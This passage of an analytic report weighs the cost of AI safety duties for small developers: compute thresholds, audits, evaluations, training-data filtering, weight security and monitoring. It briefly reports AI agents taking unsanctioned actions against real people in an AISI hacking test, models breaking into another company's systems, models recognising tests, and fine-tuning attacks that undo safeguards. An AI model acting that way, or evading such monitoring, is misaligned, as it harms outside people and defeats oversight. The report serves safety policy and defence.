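| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying |

The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so a company could keep its December promise by signing a contract and learn nothing about its safety for months. The commitment on board meetings is weaker, because companies only have to aim to hold one.

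Small teams could voluntarily adopt much of the same list, though a separate monitoring team would take up a much larger share of their staff.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Politicians disagree about whether these rules should cover start-ups. In October 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized Anthropic's draft federal bill, which treated models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

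Trinity Large is well below that threshold, so a bill based on 10²⁵ would not yet cover Arcee because of that model. But Sacks has a point about the future, because computing is getting cheaper and Arcee now has far more money. A start-up could cross 10²⁵ with a model that is years behind the leading ones, and complying with the full duties would then take time and money while protecting almost nobody.

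The states' higher threshold may also soon cover many more models. The Biden administration chose 10²⁶ in 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it. The Center for Data Innovation argues that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover far more, citing a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

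Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so projections based on them may be too high as well.

Read literally, the state laws require no release report for a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it is one of the best in the world. Large companies may publish the same information anyway. A small team that trained an equally good model with the same amount of compute would have no obligations under these laws unless it had another model above the threshold.

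This gap will grow if training keeps getting more efficient. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that first took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. The threshold would then miss dangerous models that better engineers had trained with less computing, while covering many inefficiently trained models that are harmless by the standards of the day.

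### Testing for capability instead

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This is appealing because a model that can help with a biological attack is dangerous however much computing went into it. Under such a definition, the rules would cover a dangerous model from a team of thirty but not a harmless one from a start-up.

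Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use but can't be sure what the model will be able to do. California's law requires its Department of Technology to consider whether developers can find out early if the rules cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, given how far off the public estimates of Claude's training compute were.

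A capability test would also require every developer near the threshold to run dangerous-capability evaluations just to learn whether it had any other duties. The results would depend on how hard the evaluators tried, and Apollo Research has found that models sometimes recognize when they are being tested. A team that wanted to avoid the rules could choose weak evaluations.

Combining the two methods would avoid some of these problems. Lawmakers could use a low compute threshold to decide who must run standard tests, and apply the full duties only to models that score highly. The EU's rebuttable presumption already works somewhat like this. Start-ups with ordinary models would have to do some testing and little else, which would answer much of Sacks's objection. Containment rules would still have to apply before the test results came in, because a model can escape or steal something during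 training.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could replace the state rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among state lawmakers on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. California, New York and Illinois do not impose that requirement on small frontier developers. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, uses the same definition of a frontier model as those three states.

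*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would override some state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

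Critics of Anthropic's draft prefer the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. They object, among other things, that Anthropic's draft lets outside evaluators certify themselves instead of meeting a licensing standard. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Small teams would find it especially hard to choose a good evaluator, because they have less money to spend on one and fewer specialists who could recognize a poor test.

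## Which safety duties a small AI team can meet, with what help and at what cost

A good evaluator is expensive as well as hard to choose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) loosely estimates that the most basic outside audit of an AI developer costs $300,000 to $600,000. That is 1.5–3% of the cost of a $20 million training run, and the audit covers only one of the ten duties of safety practice. But some of the other duties cost almost nothing, and a few depend more on the founder than on the budget.

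### What an outside audit buys

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing the model with ordinary access, reading documents the company gives them and interviewing key staff. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious discrepancies between the company's policies and its paperwork. But they take most of what the company tells them at face value, so they would probably miss a release rule that staff ignore.

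A second-level audit costs $1 million or more. Auditors spend months rerunning some of the company's tests and reading its decision records, and they can check whether it followed its release rule. The third and fourth levels, the highest, could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues consider the third very difficult today and the fourth infeasible.

They recommend at least a first-level audit for any developer whose models are no more than a year behind the best, which could include a small AI team. Such a team may even get more for its money than a large company would. A first-level audit covers a single system, so it normally reveals little about a company as a whole, but a small team may do little besides develop that system.

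Paying for an audit doesn't guarantee the auditors enough time. Some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release, and many share a single connection with usage caps, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Developers grant this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organization METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side".

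Developers can restrict outside investigators even after an accident. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A small team could easily offer better terms, since it could give auditors another month without adding staff.

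Goyal and colleagues also tested how much access auditors need. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of a model it could see. Seeing one internal layer was crucial for detecting lies by four open language models, and seeing more added little. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting when a developer passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Extra queries and computing helped more than access did for measuring bias between two groups.

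A team that wants to keep its weights secret could therefore show auditors only part of the model and partly compensate with more queries and computing. It is unclear how well this would work in a real audit, because the auditors were simulated and most of the models were tiny. Teams that publish their weights don't face this problem, since any auditor can download the whole model.

### Tests a team can run itself

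A small team can use free testing software instead of writing its own. Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), runs a model through a set of tasks and records what it does. Petri, from Anthropic, has one AI model hold long conversations with the model under test while another grades the transcripts for problems such as deception.

The main expense is then computing. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks, according to daily.dev. That is about $4,400 per model. An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a credible result can take eight times as many runs, which raises the cost to about $36,000 per model. Testing three versions of a model this way would cost about $107,000.

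Shorter tests are cheaper, but they can make a model look safer than it is. AISI found that tests with a fixed computing limit can understate what agents can do. In July 2026 it warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Even a long test can be cheap to run once somebody has built it. AISI has a simulated company network of about 20 computers, on which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts with either model cost less than $1,000. Designing such a network takes experts, and it would be wasteful for every small team to build its own.

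Some tests cost more to build than a team of thirty should spend alone. EquiStamp, a testing company, has received a request for a harder hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and that EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a benchmark with twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

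Biology already has a good shared test, the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research, and safety teams can get the questions, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The Forum is an industry group of large AI developers, and its safety fund helped pay for the test.

Somebody in the company still has to understand the results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists AI safety specialists, who are scarce, among the requirements for the most demanding checks. People with ordinary IT and security audit skills can do some of the others. A small team should therefore hire a specialist and contract out the ordinary checks. The specialist is also the person most likely to notice if an outside evaluator's test is poor.

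### Government testers mostly work with large developers

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements also cover tests after release, and developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

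This would be good value for a small team, because governments employ people who understand weapons and hacking and may have access to secret information. But all five of those developers are large. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, AISI describes one aim of its work as helping "leading developers" secure their systems. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, an independent tester, names Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of its partners. Testers with limited time have good reason to start with the strongest models, so a small team would probably have to show that its model was capable to get their attention.

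AISI can test open weights without the developer's permission. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and found their hacking abilities four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. A small team that publishes its weights might get the same free assessment, but by then it could no longer withdraw the model. The team would do better to offer AISI the model a month before publishing the weights.

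Developers can also refuse to give the institute access to their models. Anthropic didn't give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release in September 2026, although it gave access to similar American organizations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the British government has defended its voluntary system but hasn't ruled out a law.

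### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

For a team that plans to publish its weights, the most useful safeguard may be to remove dangerous text from the training data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this on biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data in two steps. A simple program searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents contained so few of these terms that they went straight into the training data. A small AI model, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, then checked the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. The team also tried a stricter version that removed every document the first step flagged.

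They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on the original. On one type of test about the dangerous topics, the filtered models scored no better than random guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the material that filtering had removed from their training data. Developers' usual safeguards fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but filtering was still effective after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

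That is a big improvement, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. A serious criminal group could spend a thousand times as much. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. A second technique, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics, helped prevent this. No combination of defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

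Filtering costs little compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens, and the small AI model they used as a filter took 0.83% as much computing as the training. The whole filtering process ran for a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. Arcee used 17 trillion tokens, 31 times as many, so filtering them the same way would take about 89,000 chip-hours, or $270,000 at $3 an hour. The true figure could be lower, because the filter processes the same text however large the main model is. DatologyAI was already selecting Arcee's data for quality, so a biology filter would have added one step to that work.

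A filtering mistake would cost much more than the filter itself. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a team may discover only at the end of a run that its filter failed. It might then have to train again from scratch, which a team that has spent half its money on one run can't afford. Such a team could try the filter on a small model first. Training a model the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance* takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations by the usual formula, less than 2% of what Trinity Large took.

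Filtering also doesn't work for every hazard. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but it seems much less useful for narrow topics or for making a model refuse requests. OpenAI researchers found that one version of filtering didn't work for the company's open model, gpt-oss. Hacking is an especially difficult case because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab calls filtering an open research question and suggests that a model with strong general reasoning might work out some of what the developer removed.

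### Controlling access to the model

A team that keeps its weights private can also screen what users ask and what the model answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are free to download and can check messages against the team's written rules. A small team then doesn't have to train its own filter, though someone must write the rules and review the filter's mistakes.

A team that keeps its model's weights private needs to protect them from theft. In 2024, RAND described five levels of security for weights. The first is meant to stop amateurs, the third to stop organized criminals and many insiders, and the fifth to stop the most capable states. RAND expected the fifth level to take years of work and probably government help.

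Cloud providers guard their buildings, encrypt stored files and employ security specialists, so a small team that rents its computers starts well above the first level. The team still has to decide who can copy the weights, remove access when people leave and prevent one stolen password from giving access to everything. A half-time security engineer could probably get a team to the second level, which protects against professional hackers looking for an easy target. The third level is realistic for a rich team that accepts slower work. Arcee needs to protect its weights only until it publishes them, but SSI may have to protect its weights for years against governments that want them.

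Containing a model during training is harder, even for specialists. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking test with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations." eWeek reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. A small team should run its hacking tests offline or leave them to someone else.

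Monitoring can also be expensive. At OpenAI's figure of 20% extra computing, it would add $4 million to a $20 million training run. A team like Arcee wouldn't need it while the model was only learning to predict text. If only the last tenth of the run trained agents, monitoring that part would cost about $400,000.

### Joining the Frontier Model Forum

Small teams also need to hear about other developers' problems. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous new capabilities. They have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from early 2026, describes a plan to try sharing with companies outside the group, starting with other developers of advanced models.

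The Frontier Model Forum has no minimum headcount for membership, but according to its *Our mission*, a company must have a model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A capable company behind the leaders could meet that requirement. The forum's *Membership* adds that a company must publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing risk, show that its safety reviews can delay a release, support outside research and help fund the group for at least three years.

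The safety conditions would exclude more small teams than the capability test would. Arcee and SSI have published no such guidelines, and Thinking Machines Lab hasn't named a result that would stop a release. A team that already had a review that could stop a release could meet these conditions with a few weeks of writing. For a team without such a review, creating one would be more valuable than joining.

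The Forum doesn't publish its fees. Its revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year and it had six companies on its board, so equal fees would be about $500,000 each a year, or $1.5 million over the minimum three years. That is a lot for a team of thirty, which might reasonably wait for the cheaper scheme for outsiders. It should not rely on official incident reports instead, because these go in one direction, usually from a company to an authority after the event, according to a Forum document published by NIST, the US standards agency.

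### Insurance

An insurer might insist on an audit before insuring a small team, but no insurer appears to publish a price for covering a catastrophe caused by an AI model. Insurers have been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly so companies know what their policies cover.

Insurance against a catastrophe is hard to price because nobody knows how likely one is. If a policy paid up to $1 billion and the annual chance of a claim that size were one in 10,000, the insurer would need $100,000 a year just to cover its expected losses. If the chance were one in 100, it would need $10 million, half the cost of the smaller team's training run. With so little evidence for choosing between these odds, an insurer may reasonably refuse to offer cover. A small team should check whether its existing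 policy excludes AI, and treat insurance as a way to compensate people rather than prevent harm.

### What the ten duties would cost

The table covers a team with one main model, which it tests and releases about once a year. The staff figures are estimates, measured in full-time jobs.

| Duty | Staff | Shared help available now | Other yearly cost | What money can't buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | 0.5 | Large developers' published frameworks | None | Willingness to look for bad news |
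| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 1 | Inspect, Petri, Virology Capabilities Test | $110,000 | Certainty that a low score means a harmless model |
| External testing | 0.25 | Private testers, possibly AISI or CAISI | $450,000 | A founder who acts on the results |
| Safeguards against misuse | 0.75 | gpt-oss-safeguard, published filtering code | $270,000 | Control over weights after release |
| Protection of weights | 0.5 | Cloud providers' security | $150,000 | Safety from the most capable states |
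| Containment and monitoring | 0.5 | OpenAI's published guidance, cloud networks without internet access | $100,000 | A guarantee that a strong model can't get out |
| Documentation | 0.25 | The EU's forms | $100,000 | An honest record of disagreements |
| Incident reporting | 0.1 | State reporting systems | None | Willingness to report an embarrassing mistake |
| Protected channels for concerns | 0.05 | Outside lawyers | $20,000 | Anonymity in a team of thirty |
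| Stop authority | 0.1 | Outside reviewers | $180,000 | The founder's consent |
| Total | 4 | | $1.38 million | |

The costs of evaluation and data filtering come from the calculations above. The external testing figure is the middle of Brundage and colleagues' range for a basic audit. The others rest on these assumptions:

- Protecting the weights takes two outside security tests a year at $50,000 each, plus $50,000 for equipment and software.
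- A contractor spends four months, at $25,000 a month, setting up training and testing without internet access. Extra computing for monitoring is not included.
- Documentation takes 333 hours of outside help at $300 an hour.
- An outside lawyer receives staff concerns for $20,000 a year.
- Three independent reviewers each work 20 days a year at $3,000 a day.

The 333 hours come from the official estimate for different paperwork, the reports that a rule proposed by the US Commerce Department would require from AI developers. AEI asked three chatbots to estimate the first year's work and got answers from 280 to 1,140 hours. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but official estimates can also be too low, as LifeFlight of Maine complained about the FAA's. At 1,140 hours, documentation would cost $342,000.

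The staff figures add up to four jobs, and the duties divide among them fairly naturally. One person would run the evaluations. A second would build the safeguards and deal with outside testers. A third, a security engineer, would protect the weights and training runs. The fourth would analyze hazards, keep the records, report incidents and prepare evidence for the reviewers.

Four people can't watch a training run around the clock, because that alone takes at least 4.2 full-time workers. They would depend on automatic pauses and take turns on call.

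### The same program in two teams

If each of the four employees costs $400,000 a year, including benefits and taxes, the program comes to $2.98 million. That would be about 15% of the cost of a $20 million training run for a team of 30, and just under 0.04% of the funds of a team of 50 with $8 billion.

| | Team of 30, $20 million run | Team of 50, $8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million program | 15% of the run | 0.04% of funds |
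| Same program with salaries of $1 million | 27% of the run | 0.07% of funds |
| Four safety staff | 13% of the team | 8% of the team |
| Five more for round-the-clock monitoring | 30% of the team | 18% of the team |

*The last row counts all nine safety staff.*

SSI has vastly more money than the other team but a similar number of people. It could buy every service in the table many times over and still have to take four of its fifty people away from research, or hire four more and get them to understand that research. The researchers with the right skills for safety work are also the people it most wants for its main project.

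Money is a real obstacle for the smaller team in the year of a big run. It could run a reduced program for about $1.2 million, or 6% of the cost of the run. This would cover two safety staff ($800,000), tests of one version of the model ($36,000), data filtering ($270,000) and 20 days of outside review in total ($60,000), but no outside audit, security tests or legal help. That seems reasonable for a model that is well behind the leaders, as Trinity Large was. For a capable model, cutting the audit would be a bad choice, because with only two safety staff, anyone else would be unlikely to notice their mistakes.

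The burden can also shrink quickly. The full program would cost at most 2% of what Arcee raised in September 2026.

A rich small lab could do more for other small labs than they can do for themselves. If SSI spent 0.1% of its funds on shared tests, that would be $8 million, more than the Frontier Model Forum's total revenue of $5 million over two years. The money could buy the unpublished software flaws that EquiStamp needs, for example. SSI would benefit too, since it will need hard tests for its own models. But a funder may be tempted to influence the tests it pays for, so the testers would need control over the questions and the results.

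### Can AI agents do the work?

If four people are too many for a small team, AI agents might do some of their work. They are already good at checking that tests are sound. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that looks for faults in a benchmark's tasks. Checking 500 tasks costs $200 to $400, less than an hour or two of a consultant's time, so a small team could easily afford to check every benchmark it uses.

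Running models is also getting much cheaper. The price of a given level of performance has been falling between nine-fold and 900-fold a year, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Even at the slowest rate, a job that costs $9,000 in computing today would cost $1,000 next year. A team that wants the strongest available agent won't save as much.

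Agents can also do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and excessive flattery, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is encouraging for a team of thirty with nobody to spare for this work.

But the researchers had already chosen the failures and found ways to measure them. Once a failure can be measured, an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that help. A small team also needs someone to notice problems that aren't being measured yet, such as a customer using the model in a way nobody planned for.

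Agents are much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In the TASTE test (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), models choose the better of two research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. General progress in AI has not yet fixed this weakness. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

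Proposals are harder to judge than many everyday safety decisions, and experts disagree about them too. Still, choosing which hazard to study first or deciding whether a strange result matters takes similar judgment. A person can make these decisions in a few hours a week. Handing them to an agent would save a small team little time, and the team would be relying on the agent for the task the agent does worst.

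AI agents are most useful for evaluation, safeguards and documentation, which take up two of the four full-time jobs in the table. If agents halved that work, the team would need three safety staff instead of four, or 10% of a team of thirty. Agents could also sort alerts overnight, though a person would still have to be on call.

An agent that tests a model for hacking needs tools and permissions, which it may misuse, as AISI's agents did. If the agent runs on the same model it is testing, it may miss problems that the model itself would miss, or fail to report them. A small team can reduce both risks by limiting the agent's permissions and running it on another company's model.

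None of this makes an agent as independent as an outside reviewer, since the founder controls it and it has no reputation to lose by staying silent. An automatic limit can stop a training run overnight, but someone other than the founder has to be able to prevent the founder from restarting it.
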